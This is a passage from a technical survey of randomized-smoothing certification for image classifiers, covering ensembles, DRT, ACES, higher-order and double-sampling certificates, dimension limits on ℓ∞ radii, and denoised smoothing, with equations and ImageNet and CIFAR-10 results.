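SmoothAdv shifts training effort towards images that the network already labels confidently. The ordinary loss on such an image is close to zero, so the image hardly affects training. The attack pushes the image back towards the decision boundary, which raises its loss and makes it affect training again. For an image that the network barely recognizes through the noise, the attack does harm, because the network trains only on the attacked version and never on the easier original. The ImageNet figures fit this account. At σ = 1.0, SmoothAdv labels 40% of images correctly and plain noise training labels 44%. But half of SmoothAdv's correct predictions have a radius of at least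 3.0, compared with about a quarter (12 out of 44) for plain noise training.

MACER applies its radius penalty only to images that the averaged prediction already classifies correctly, so a misclassified image contributes only the ordinary classification loss. This may be why its clean accuracy does not fall. MACER also seems to help the easiest images less than its design suggests. At σ = 1.0, its accuracy drops from 48% on clean images to 14% at radius 3.0, so it keeps 29% of its clean accuracy, hardly more than plain noise training does. At that noise level, it leads plain noise training by 4 points in clean accuracy and 6 at radius 2.0, but only 2 at radius 3.0. At σ = 0.5, the lead shrinks from 7 points in clean accuracy to 2 at radius 1.5. Some of the lead may come from the longer training and the second noisy copy per image, which the comparison does not hold fixed.

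The consistency penalty ignores the label. On an image where the correct class has 40% of the votes and a rival has 60%, it pulls the predictions on the noisy copies towards their mean, which favours the rival. The ordinary loss pulls them towards the correct class, and the balance depends on λ. If the penalty outweighs that loss, the network consistently misclassifies the image. In an extreme case on MNIST, with λ = 40, Jeong and Shin often obtained classifiers that returned the largest possible radius for every image, even with accuracy no better than chance.

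## Combining several networks, 2021 to 2022

The training methods of 2019 to 2021 all produced a single ResNet-50, whose fixed size limited how many noisy images it could classify correctly. The next improvement came from an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined into one prediction. Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any base classifier, so an ensemble can replace the single network without a new kind of certificate. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) states this explicitly for weighted averages of networks.

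### Why averaging suits a majority vote

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) combines k networks that differ only in their random seeds. For each noisy copy of an image, the ensemble averages the networks' raw class scores and votes for the class with the highest average. CERTIFY then counts these votes as before. Later papers call the method Boosting, after the title, but it is unrelated to the older machine-learning technique of that name.

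The margin on a noisy copy is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and the vote is correct when the margin is positive. To certify a large radius, a smoothed classifier needs a positive margin on nearly every noisy copy. Steadier scores therefore enlarge the radius even on images that a single network already gets right. They make no difference to an ordinary classifier on those images, because it needs a positive margin only on the image itself.

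Suppose that across noisy copies the margin has mean μ and variance s². Averaging similar networks leaves the expected mean unchanged. If the margins of any two networks have correlation ζ, the variance of the averaged margin is

s² · (1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k.

With ζ = 0, the variance falls to s²/k. With ζ = 1, the networks all react to the noise in the same way, so averaging does not reduce the variance. In between, the variance approaches ζs² as k grows, because averaging removes only the variation that the networks do not share. Horváth and colleagues also model the variation between training runs, which shrinks according to a formula of the same form.

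If the margin follows a bell curve and only two classes compete, then p_A = Φ(μ/s), and the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is simply σμ/s. Here is an invented example with μ = 1, s² = 1, ζ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, ignoring sampling error:

| Networks | Margin variance | Standard deviation | p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 84.1% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 92.1% | 0.71 |
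| 10 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 96.0% | 0.88 |
| Unlimited | 0.25 | 0.50 | 97.7% | 1.00 |

Averaging cannot correct the prediction for an image whose mean margin is negative. With μ = −0.5 and the other values unchanged, going from one network to three lowers the correct class's share from 31% to 24%. An ensemble should therefore improve certified accuracy at large radii more than clean accuracy.

Taking more noisy samples from a single network only tightens the estimate of the same p_A, so it is no substitute for combining networks. Horváth and colleagues fitted their model to 50 small networks on CIFAR-10 and calculated the effect for one image with 1,000 noisy samples. Using 50 networks instead of one raised the expected certified radius by 191%, while taking 50 times as many samples from one network raised it by 28%. The model matched the measured score distributions very well at σ = 0.25 but less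 well at σ = 1.0, where the assumption that noise shifts the scores linearly starts to fail.

An ImageNet experiment compared one consistency-trained ResNet-50 using 300,000 samples with an ensemble of three using 100,000, which takes the same number of network runs. At σ = 1.0, the extra samples raised the single network's certified accuracy at radius 3.0 from 16.6% to 16.8%, while the ensemble reached 20.2%. The single network did better only at radius 4.0, with 11.4% against zero, because 100,000 samples are too few to certify a radius that large.

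An average of three consistency-trained networks certified more images than its best member at every noise level and radius tested. The gain ranged from 0.4 to 4.4 points and was usually between 2.0 and 3.2. Clean accuracy rose by about one point. Averaging helps less when training has already removed much of the variation. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, using ten networks instead of one raised the average certified radius (ACR) by 21% with plain noise training, 7% with consistency regularization and 3% with SmoothAdv.

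An ensemble whose members differ in quality can be less accurate than its best member. Salman and colleagues had trained the three SmoothAdv networks for ImageNet at σ = 1.0 with different attack sizes, and the networks' clean accuracies ranged from 32.0% to 40.6%. An ensemble of the three had a clean accuracy of 38.6%, lower than that of the best network, but its certified accuracy at radius 3.0 was 21.2%, higher than that of any of the three.

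### Cutting the cost of certification

Certifying an image with three networks takes three times as long as with one. Horváth and colleagues needed 8.75 hours on two graphics cards to certify 500 ImageNet images with one ResNet-50, and 26.2 hours with three. They propose two ways to reduce this time.

Adaptive sampling fixes a target radius in advance and tests only whether the image can be certified at that radius. It runs in stages of, for example, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 fresh noisy copies. After each stage, it computes a lower and an upper confidence bound on p_A. It certifies the image if the lower bound is high enough for the target radius, stops without certifying it if the upper bound is too low, and otherwise moves to the next stage. Each of the four stages gets a quarter of the permitted failure probability, which keeps the overall confidence at 99.9%. Because this makes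 the test at each stage stricter, the last stage uses 120,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000.

Sampling in stages helps most when the target radius is small. At σ = 0.25, certifying a radius of 0.25 requires a p_A of 84.1%. For a single consistency-trained network on CIFAR-10, 85% of the attempts at this radius ended after the first 100 samples. A radius of 0.75 requires a p_A of 99.87%, which even 1,000 unanimous votes are too few to prove, so the early stages can only reject images that clearly fall short.

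The other method, K-Consensus, first runs only the K members that were most accurate on a separate set of noisy images. If they all agree, it averages their scores and skips the remaining members. The certificate remains valid because this shortcut is part of the base classifier.

For ten consistency-trained networks on CIFAR-10, the two methods together cut certification time 67-fold at radius 0.25 and 10-fold at radius 0.75, both at σ = 0.25. They did not lower certified accuracy, which was 70.4% and 52.0%, compared with 70.4% and 51.6% for the full procedure. Stopping too early did lower the ACR. With K = 2 and ordinary sampling, certification ran 3.25 times faster, but the ACR was 0.576 instead of 0.583. A single network had an ACR of 0.546, so this setting kept about four fifths of the ensemble's gain. With K = 5, the ACR was again 0.583 and certification ran 1.6 times faster.

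On ImageNet, adaptive sampling alone reduced the number of samples by a factor of up to 42 without a significant loss of accuracy. It only determines whether an input can be certified at one radius, so a full accuracy curve needs a separate run for every radius. It also speeds up single networks, which still need less computation than ensembles under the same procedure. Neither method shortens training, which took 85 hours on four GPUs for each consistency-trained ResNet-50.

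### DRT: training the members to differ

Networks that differ only in their random seeds still react similarly to noise. Yang, Li and colleagues therefore trained the networks in an ensemble jointly to react differently, a method called diversity-regularized training, or DRT (*On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, 2021).

It rests on a theorem about the ensemble's average margin M, measured here in probabilities instead of raw scores. Let G be the gradient of that margin, the direction and rate of its steepest increase, and let β bound how fast the gradient of each network's class probabilities can change. Moving a distance r from the image lowers the margin by at most about ‖G‖r, plus an allowance of βr² for curvature. The ensemble's prediction is thus safe up to radius r if, for every rival class,

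‖G‖ ≤ M/r − βr.

The ensemble can be safe only if ‖G‖ ≤ M/r + βr. A large margin M and a small average gradient G make this condition easier to meet. The average is small when the networks' gradients point in opposing directions, so that a perturbation that hurts one network helps another.

DRT adds two penalties to the training loss for each pair of networks. The gradient penalty is the length of the sum of their two margin gradients, which falls when the gradients shrink or oppose each other. The margin penalty is the runner-up class's probability minus the correct class's, summed over the two networks. DRT applies both penalties to noisy copies of the training images, and only when both networks label the copy correctly.

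The theorem motivates the loss but explains little about performance at large radii. Yang and colleagues prove that averaging a network's probabilities over Gaussian noise keeps β at or below 2/σ². If β is set to this bound, the first condition cannot hold beyond a radius of about 0.71σ, because M cannot exceed 1. At σ = 1.0, that limit is about 0.71, far below the radii of 2 and 3 where DRT performs best. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions become coarse at large radii, and they certify their ensembles with ordinary randomized smoothing.

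They built their ImageNet ensembles from three ResNet-50s and combined the members in two ways, by averaging probabilities or by following the network with the widest margin on each noisy copy. The results were nearly the same. The table gives the best result of each method at each radius, in per cent, with the clean accuracy of the same ensemble:

| Radius | Boosting, certified | Boosting, clean | DRT, certified | DRT, clean |
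|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 46.8 | 52.2 |
| 1 | 44.6 | 57.0 | 44.4 | 49.8 |
| 1.5 | 38.4 | 57.0 | 39.8 | 49.8 |
| 2 | 28.6 | 44.6 | 30.4 | – |
| 3 | 21.2 | 38.6 | 23.4 | – |

The Boosting column contains results from four ensembles, three trained with consistency regularization and the last with SmoothAdv. The dashes for DRT mean that no figures were published. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) lists a clean accuracy of 49.8% at radii 2 and 3, but that figure almost certainly belongs to the σ = 0.5 ensemble, which cannot certify such radii. The σ = 1.0 ensemble can, but it is probably much less accurate on clean images. The paper's 55.2% for DRT at radius 1 comes from an ensemble trained without DRT.

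At radius 0.5, DRT trails Boosting by 10.2 points, and about half of this gap seems to come from the noise level. Boosting certifies 57.0% with σ = 0.25 and 52.0% with σ = 0.5. Yang and colleagues seem to have used no σ = 0.25 ensemble on ImageNet, since their plain-noise baseline has the accuracies of a σ = 0.5 network. An ensemble of SmoothAdv networks certifies 50.2% without the DRT penalties and 46.8% with them.

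That last loss reflects the same trade-off as in single-network training, since the DRT penalties do not directly help with images that the ensemble misclassifies. For SmoothAdv networks with averaged probabilities, DRT lowered the best clean accuracy from 55.2% to 49.8%, left certified accuracy at radius 1 unchanged at 44.4%, and raised it at radius 2 from 28.2% to 30.4%. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty helped most at the larger radii.

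SmoothAdv also accounts for much of DRT's lead at radius 3, where it was already the strongest single-network method. DRT raised the certified accuracy of the averaged SmoothAdv ensemble only from 22.0% to 23.2%. It helped networks with plain noise training more, raising them from 14.4% to 18.4%, but a single SmoothAdv network had 20.4%. Yang and colleagues say that DRT with plain noise training matches or beats SmoothAdv at about half the training time. Their ImageNet results do not support this, since a single SmoothAdv network certifies more images at every radius they list.

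### ACES: certifying the choice of network

Both methods leave clean accuracy far below that of an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Robust and Accurate* with ACES, which chooses, for each image, between a smoothed classifier and an ordinary, more accurate network.

The choice itself needs protection. If a small perturbation could switch an image from the smoothed classifier to the ordinary network, a certificate from the smoothed classifier would be worthless. ACES therefore applies randomized smoothing to the selector as well:

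1. On each noisy copy, compute the entropy of the robust network's class probabilities, which is low when the network is confident. If it is at or below a threshold θ, the copy votes for the smoothed classifier.
2. Certify both the selector's majority vote and the smoothed classifier's label. Each gets half the permitted failure probability, so that together they hold with 99.9% confidence.
3. If the selector chooses the smoothed classifier, return its label with the smaller of the two certified radii.
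4. If the selector chooses the ordinary network, return that network's label with no certificate.

When the selector's vote is too close to call, ACES returns a label only if the two classifiers agree, again without a certificate, and otherwise abstains. The ordinary network runs only once per image, so it can be large at little cost. On ImageNet, Horváth and colleagues used EfficientNet-B7, which has a clean accuracy of 83.4%, with a consistency-trained ResNet-50 as the robust network. These are the results at σ = 0.5, in per cent:

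| Threshold θ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1 | Certified at 1.5 | Sent to the smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 80.0 | 32.6 | 28.2 | 23.0 | 45.0 |
| 0.2 | 75.4 | 41.2 | 35.8 | 30.0 | 63.8 |
| 0.3 | 68.8 | 44.4 | 39.2 | 32.8 | 78.0 |
| 1.0 | 57.2 | 48.8 | 42.2 | 34.6 | 100 |

Lowering θ from 1.0 to 0.3 raises clean accuracy by 11.6 points and lowers certified accuracy at radius 1 by only 3.0 points, because the images no longer sent to the smoothed classifier are mostly ones it could not certify. At θ = 0.1, the selector's own choice holds at radius 1 on just 31.8% of images, which caps certified accuracy at that radius however good the robust network is. The user can change θ after training, and one set of votes is enough to evaluate every threshold.

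At a given noise level, ACES certifies no more images than its smoothed classifier would alone. Its 42.2% at radius 1 in the comparison by Carlini and colleagues is the result at θ = 1.0, where every image goes to the smoothed classifier. The benefit of ACES is that, with a σ = 1.0 robust network, it had 66.8% clean accuracy and certified 22.6% of images at radius 2, a combination no single smoothed network in the study could match. But the added clean accuracy comes without protection from attack. At θ = 0.1, ACES labels 80.0% of images correctly but certifies only 33.6%, even at a radius of 0.25.

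*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) mixes the two networks' probabilities instead of choosing one network, giving the robust network a weight α and the accurate one 1 − α. The accurate network can contribute at most 1 − α to the gap between two classes, even if an attacker fully controls it. The mixture therefore keeps its label wherever the robust network's margin stays above (1 − α)/α. This requires α to be more than one half and the robust network's margin to be certified, not only its label. At α = 0.8, the robust network's winning class must stay more than 25 percentage points ahead throughout the certified ball.

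## Attempts to prove a larger radius for the same network, and the limits found, 2020 to 2022

Several groups tried to prove a larger radius for an already trained network, rather than change the base classifier through better training or ensembles. Cohen and colleagues had shown that their radius is the largest that can be proved from the vote shares alone, so proving a larger one requires further measurements of the network.

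Such measurements can rule out the linear base classifier that is the worst case in the proof, leaving a milder worst case. Certification then becomes the optimization problem of finding, among all base classifiers that agree with every measurement at the image x, the one that gives class A the fewest votes at x + δ. If class A still has more than half the votes for every δ shorter than r, r is a valid radius. Each extra measurement shrinks the set of candidates, so the radius grows or stays the same.

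No measurement can prove a radius larger than the distance at which the smoothed classifier's prediction changes. Cohen and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier smoothed with σ = 0.25, using perturbations larger than its certified radii, and the attack succeeded on some images. For those images, no certificate can exceed the length of the successful perturbation.

### Measuring the gradient

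The noise smooths out the base classifier's sharp boundaries, so the vote share p_A changes gradually as an image changes and has a gradient. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) measured this gradient along with p_A in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*. For a given p_A, a linear classifier has the steepest possible gradient, φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A))/σ, where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, so a gentler measured gradient rules out a linear classifier.

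The new worst case is a slab. Class A lies between two parallel boundaries perpendicular to the perturbation, one ahead of the image at a distance of w₁σ and one behind it, at w₂σ with w₂ negative. Two equations fix the boundaries, and a third gives the radius R = σr at which class A's share falls to one half:

Φ(w₁) − Φ(w₂) = p_A,

φ(w₁) − φ(w₂) = σ · (length of the gradient),

Φ(w₁ − r) − Φ(w₂ − r) = ½.

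(The published version reverses the two terms of the second equation, which would give a linear classifier a gradient of negative length.) The radius grows because some of the votes against class A now lie behind the image. An attacker who moves the image forward shifts the noise away from those votes, and so gains less than if all the votes against class A lay ahead.

At p_A = 80%, the vote share alone certifies a radius of 0.84σ. The equations raise this to 1.01σ if the gradient is half as steep as a linear classifier's, and to 1.27σ if it is zero. At p_A = 99%, a gradient of zero raises the radius only from 2.33σ to 2.58σ. At the highest p_A that 100,000 votes can establish, the radius can rise from 3.81σ to 3.98σ. Knowing the gradient therefore adds little to the radius for images with near-unanimous votes, which determine certified accuracy at large radii.

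Measuring the gradient also takes many samples. The method uses only the network's labels, so it must estimate the gradient by averaging the noise over the copies that received the right label. Mohapatra and colleagues estimated that this would take nearly a trillion samples per ImageNet image, because the gradient has 150,528 components. However, the ℓ2 radius depends only on the gradient's length, which they found a way to bound with fewer samples. They compute two averages from separate samples and take their dot product, in which the random errors cancel on average. Squaring a single average would overstate the length, because the errors would add to it.

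This still took 1,250,000 samples per ImageNet image, 12.5 times the usual number. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported, that takes about 23 minutes per image. Mohapatra and colleagues reused the 2019 networks and computed the plain vote-share certificate from the same number of samples. They published the ImageNet results only as plots and described the ℓ2 gain as marginal, with most of it at small radii.

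The gain in certified radius was larger against attackers who cannot choose their direction freely. The certified region is shortest in the direction exactly opposite to the gradient and extends further in every other direction, so it is no longer a ball. That shortest direction limits the ℓ2 radius, but an attacker who may change only the red values of an image usually cannot move the image in that direction. Certified radii on ImageNet grew significantly against such an attacker.

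Higher-order derivatives would, in principle, close the rest of the gap. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that a vote share under Gaussian noise equals its Taylor series everywhere, so all its derivatives at one image determine it at every other image. Knowing all of them would be enough to compute the exact region where class A keeps more than half the votes. A small certified radius may therefore reflect missing information about the network rather than a weakness in it. This matters for the limits that other groups proved for high-dimensional images that year, because those limits assume that only vote shares are known.

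### Why small changes to every pixel are hard to certify

An attacker who may change every value in an image by up to t has an ℓ∞ budget of t. Changing every value by the full t gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of t√d, where d is the number of values. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d ≈ 388, so changing every value by one grey level (1/255) gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.52, and changing every value by 8/255 gives a norm of about 12.2. The radius of 3.0 at which DRT certified 23.4% of images therefore protects against a change of just under two grey levels in every value.

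Certifying 8/255 this way is not feasible. Sampling limits the certified radius to 3.81σ, so a radius of 12.2 needs noise with a standard deviation σ of at least 3.2. That is more than three times the range from black to white, and clean accuracy had already fallen to 44% at σ = 1.0.

For Gaussian noise, the general rule follows from the work of Cohen and colleagues. They proved that if only the vote shares are known, the set of perturbations one can certify is exactly the ℓ2 ball given by their certified radius R. To certify an ℓp radius, one must fit an ℓp ball inside it. For p above 2, the points of the ℓp ball that stick out furthest are those that change every value equally. A change of t in every value has an ℓp norm of t · d^(1/p) and an ℓ2 norm of t · d^(1/2), so the largest ℓp radius is

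R · d^(1/p − 1/2).

For the ℓ∞ norm, the radius is R/√d, so at a fixed noise level and vote share it shrinks towards zero as the number of pixels grows.

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) summarizes three papers from 2020 that showed that using a different kind of noise does not remove the problem. Blum and colleagues found that noise strong enough to certify high-dimensional images has such high variance that the classifier becomes trivial. Kumar and colleagues proved that the ℓp radius falls at the rate d^(1/p − 1/2) for one class of noise distributions, and Greg Yang and colleagues extended this result to more distributions.

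A short argument gives the same rate under simple assumptions. Suppose that there are two classes and that we know only p_A. Suppose also that the noise comes from a continuous distribution and that its d values are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance σ². Then for p above 2, nobody can certify an ℓp radius larger than

σ · (1 + √(p_A/(1 − p_A))) · d^(1/p − 1/2).

1. Take a base classifier that looks only at an image's overall brightness, S, which is the sum of all d values divided by √d. It returns class A when S is below a threshold, set so that class A gets exactly the share p_A at x.
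2. The noise in different pixels partly cancels in the sum, so S has a variance of only σ², however large d is. A change of t in every value does not cancel and moves S by t√d.
3. Chebyshev's inequality, in its one-sided form, limits how often any random quantity can fall far from its mean. It puts the threshold at most σ√(p_A/(1 − p_A)) above the mean of S, and it leaves class A with less than half the votes once the shift exceeds the threshold by more than σ.
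4. The smoothed label therefore changes when t√d exceeds σ(1 + √(p_A/(1 − p_A))). The ℓp norm of this perturbation is t · d^(1/p), which gives the bound.

Real networks do not classify images by brightness, but the vote share alone is not enough to rule out a network that does. The bound is loose when one class gets nearly all the votes. At p_A = 99%, it allows an ℓ∞ radius of up to 10.9σ/√d, while Gaussian noise certifies 2.33σ/√d. A better choice of noise might certify a radius between these two, but it could not remove the factor of 1/√d.

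In 2019, Cohen and colleagues had answered the concern that their method suits only small images by arguing that the noise level can grow with the image. They show a hummingbird under noise of σ = 0.5 that is easy to recognize at 224 by 224 pixels and hard to recognize at 56 by 56. By their argument from averaging blocks of pixels, doubling the width and height of an image with d values and an ℓ2 radius of R doubles that radius. But the larger image also has four times as many values, so its ℓ∞ radius is 2R/√(4d) = R/√d, the same as before. If the ℓ2 radius had stayed at R, the ℓ∞ radius would have shrunk.

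ImageNet images have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images, so certified ℓ2 radii could be seven times as large if the larger images showed nothing new and the task were equally hard. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 22% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.0 and 19% of ImageNet images at radius 2.0, only twice as far. Spread evenly over every value in the image, these radii equal changes of 4.6 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on ImageNet. The comparison is rough, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. Later work on adaptive masking tries to improve ℓ∞ certificates by shrinking the part of the image that the classifier uses.

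The ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, has no such problem with dimension. It is never smaller than the ℓ2 norm, so any ℓ2 certificate is also an ℓ1 certificate with the same radius. Uniform noise works better than Gaussian noise for ℓ1 but performs poorly for ℓ2. Mohapatra and colleagues used the gradient to significantly raise the ℓ1 radii of Gaussian-smoothed ImageNet networks, but the best uniform-noise results were still better. Levine and Feizi improved on these results in 2021. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites their work as evidence that simply adding noise is not the best approach for ℓ1.

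### A second vote with shorter noise

Li and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the 2018 Rényi bound) thought the gradient helped too little to justify the samples it requires. Their method, double sampling, measures how often the network predicts the winning label under a second noise distribution. On ImageNet, the second distribution is the original noise without any samples longer than a limit T.

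Ordinary Gaussian noise is a poor choice for this, because in high dimensions its length hardly varies. At σ = 0.5 on a 224 by 224 image, nearly every sample has a length within about 1 of 194, so a vote on the shorter samples adds little. Li and colleagues therefore smooth with a generalized Gaussian, whose density is proportional to

‖ε‖^(−2k) · exp(−‖ε‖²/(2σ′²)), with σ′ = σ√(d/(d − 2k)).

Here ε is the noise, and adjusting σ′ keeps the noise's root-mean-square length the same as the ordinary Gaussian's. The setting k controls how much the length varies. With k = d/2 − 4, the value used for ImageNet, 90% of samples have a length between about 113 and 270.

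Suppose class A gets 60% of all the votes, including every vote on the shorter half of the noise. The votes it loses then all come from the longer half. The linear classifier that limits the ordinary certificate could not produce this result, because it loses nearly as large a share of votes on short noise as on long. The brightness classifier behind the dimension limit is also linear, so the second vote rules it out too.

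The certificate for one image takes four steps:

1. Estimate confidence intervals for class A's share under each of the two distributions.
2. Guess a radius r and consider a perturbation δ of that length. Because both distributions are the same in every direction, one direction is enough.
3. Find the base classifier that agrees with both shares and gives class A the fewest votes at x + δ. It awards a noise vector ε to class A if p(ε − δ) < λ₁p(ε) + λ₂q(ε), where p and q are the two noise densities. A binary search finds the constants λ₁ and λ₂ that match the shares.
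4. If class A keeps more than half the votes, try a larger r, and otherwise a smaller one.

Since the true shares are uncertain, step 3 has to use the least favourable pair within the two intervals. That pair need not have both shares at their lowest, because if the share on short noise is higher and the overall share is unchanged, the share on long noise must be lower. Li and colleagues prove that the worst pair always lies on the edge of the permitted range, which makes it quick to find. The optimization uses only one-dimensional integrals, and its running time hardly depends on the size of the network.

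They also prove that the radius can grow with the size of the image. The theorem assumes that the base classifier makes no mistakes within a ball holding a fixed share of Gaussian noise, except on a set of probability zero. It also requires a k between d/2 − 15 and d/2, and a sufficiently large d. The certified ℓ2 radius is then at least 0.02σ√d. If a 224 by 224 image is large enough for the theorem to apply, this is 7.8σ, about twice the sampling ceiling of the ordinary certificate. In the ℓ∞ norm, it protects against a change of 0.02σ in every value, whatever the resolution. The result depends on the generalized Gaussian, because they prove that with k further from d/2, no certification method can reach a radius that grows in proportion to √d.

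Tests on ImageNet networks suggested that many images may satisfy the assumption, but no finite sample can prove that a classifier makes no mistakes. If all 100,000 samples of short noise receive the same class, the proven share for that class is 99.993%. The remaining 0.007% could all belong to another class and lie where they help the attacker most. In simulations with an overall share of 60%, this small uncertainty quickly suppressed the √d growth in the radius. Double sampling still certified more than the vote share alone did, and more samples widened the gap.

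Li and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet network trained by Salman and colleagues at σ = 0.5 and certified 100 test images with different numbers of samples. Extra samples raised certified accuracy under double sampling but hardly changed it under the ordinary certificate. With the usual 100,000 samples, they report that double sampling gives consistently larger radii than the ordinary certificate for several training methods and on all three datasets they tested. The radii continued to grow with 200,000 to 800,000 samples. These gains are over an ordinary certificate for the same generalized noise, and they are not directly comparable with results from Gaussian smoothing because the votes differ.

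### What further measurements could achieve

Li and colleagues prove that, with two classes, one extra noise distribution is enough for a perfect certificate if its noise falls only where the base classifier returns class A. All samples from it then vote for class A, and the two vote shares together determine the classifier's decision region exactly. However, choosing such noise requires already knowing the decision region.

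Ettedgui and colleagues ask what one can achieve without that knowledge. Normally, the same noise distribution is used to define the smoothed classifier and to probe the base classifier during certification. They keep one distribution fixed to define the smoothed classifier and use any number of others only to probe the base classifier. The extra probing does not change the predictions, so it does not reduce clean accuracy.

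To show how much an ordinary certificate can miss, they smooth with noise drawn uniformly from a ball and consider cone-shaped decision boundaries. In the extreme case, the base classifier returns class A everywhere. The vote is unanimous, but it gives no information about points outside the ball, so the certificate has to treat every such point as another class and can count only votes from the overlap between the original ball and the shifted one. In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, and even a small shift leaves little overlap. For a fixed ball and shift, the certified vote share tends to zero as the dimension grows, although the true share is 100%.

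Keeping the ball's size fixed exaggerates the result compared with practice, because the noise per pixel shrinks as pixels are added. If the ball grows with √d, so that each value keeps the same noise level σ, the overlap approaches a constant. The certificate then reaches a radius of about 1.35σ at any resolution, although the true radius is infinite.

Ettedgui and colleagues proved that the ordinary certificate for uniform noise is too small wherever the correct class's vote share rises as the ball grows. They tested three CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with such noise. When they enlarged the ball slightly, the share rose on nearly half of the correctly classified images. This figure doesn't show how much the share rose. On images where it barely changes, sampling error alone could produce an apparent rise about half the time, so the result gives little indication of how much larger the radii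 could be.

Their main theorem states that a finite set of noise distributions can bring the certificate as close to perfect as one likes. The proof divides the space around the image into small cubes and measures the vote in each. A cube counts for class A only if class A wins every vote in it, so the result never overstates class A's true share, and smaller cubes bring it closer to that share. The number of cubes grows exponentially with the number of pixel values, so the construction is impossible for any real image.

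Prior knowledge about the boundary can sharply reduce the number of distributions needed. If the boundary is known to be a cone with its tip at the image, two balls of different sizes are enough to determine its angle and hence the perfect certificate. For a real network, nobody knows the boundary's shape in advance. Even a modest number of distributions requires finding a constant for each, like λ₁ and λ₂ in double sampling, and each step of that search needs a new round of random sampling. Ettedgui and colleagues reduce the sampling to two dimensions when the distributions are Gaussian, but they describe the search as a hard optimization problem and leave working certificates to later research.

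## Denoising before classifying, 2020 to 2022

Progress on ImageNet still depended on base classifiers that label noisy images well. Denoised smoothing removes most of the noise from each noisy copy of an image and passes the result to an ordinary classifier, which does not need to be trained on noise. In 2020 it was well behind networks trained on noise. In 2022, with a diffusion model as the denoiser, it raised the best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 57% to 71%.

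### A denoiser in front of an unmodified classifier

In *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), Salman, Sun and colleagues set out to certify classifiers without retraining them. A company that sells image recognition online may not want to maintain a second, robust model, and its customers cannot change the model it sells. PyTorch's standard ResNet-50 was not trained on noise, and smoothing it directly certified only 4% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 12%.

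They therefore put a denoiser D, a network that turns a noisy image into an estimate of the clean one, in front of the classifier f:

g(x) = the class c that maximizes P( f(D(x + noise)) = c ).

Denoised smoothing needs no new proof, because the denoiser D followed by the classifier f is itself a base classifier. If the denoiser works badly, the votes agree less and the radius shrinks, but the certificate stays valid. Attackers had broken several earlier defences that tried to remove the attacker's perturbation from an image before classifying it. Such a perturbation can take almost any form, whereas the denoiser in denoised smoothing only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added.

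Unlike Lecuyer and colleagues, who fine-tuned the classifier behind PixelDP's autoencoder, Salman and colleagues left the classifier alone and trained only the denoiser, using two losses. The usual one for denoising is the mean squared error between D(x + noise) and x, which requires neither labels nor a classifier. The other, the stability loss, is

CE( F(D(x + noise)), f(x) ),

the cross-entropy between the classifier's probabilities F on the denoised copy and the label f(x) that it gives the clean image. The classifier's weights stay fixed, but its gradients show the denoiser which errors change the label. If the classifier is closed to outsiders, one can train the denoiser on a substitute classifier and hope that the result carries over. Denoisers trained with the stability loss left strange artefacts in the pictures, yet they certified more ImageNet images than denoisers trained on squared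 error alone.

For ImageNet, Salman and colleagues used DnCNN, a convolutional network, as the denoiser, with a separate copy for each noise level. They trained it for five epochs on squared error and 20 more on the stability loss. With ResNet-50 as the classifier, this took about 51 hours on four graphics cards, nearly as long as the 54 hours Zhai and colleagues needed to train a ResNet-50 on noisy images. The method avoided retraining the classifier but saved little computation for anyone with only one classifier to protect.

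Salman and colleagues' method, denoised smoothing, certified 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 when the denoiser was trained with the classifier it would protect, and 31% when it was trained with a substitute. For a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images, they reported 52%, three points more than Cohen and colleagues had published. Salman and colleagues regarded noise-trained networks as an upper limit for their method because those networks can adapt every weight to the noise.

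On ImageNet, the gap between denoised classifiers and noise-trained networks widened as the noise increased, because a small denoiser leaves more errors in a noisier image and the classifier was never trained to ignore them. But CIFAR-10 results suggest that the main problem was too little denoiser training. On that dataset, Salman and colleagues trained denoisers from scratch on the stability loss for 600 epochs. With full access to the classifier, they reached certified accuracies of 41% at radius 0.5 and 13% at radius 1.5, compared with 45% and 13% for noise-trained networks. They judged this training too computationally demanding on ImageNet.

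They also tested the method on four commercial services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose internals they could not see. Denoising each noisy copy of an image before sending it raised certified accuracy on all four. To save on fees, they used 100 ImageNet images and 100 noisy copies of each. At σ = 0.25, 100 unanimous votes certify a radius of only about 0.38, so the test demonstrated the method but did not provide a strong guarantee.

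### One denoiser for every noise level

The denoiser that minimizes squared error returns the average of all the clean images that could lie behind a noisy image y, weighted by how probable each one is. An old result in statistics expresses this average without listing the candidates:

best estimate = y + σ² · ∇ log p_σ(y).

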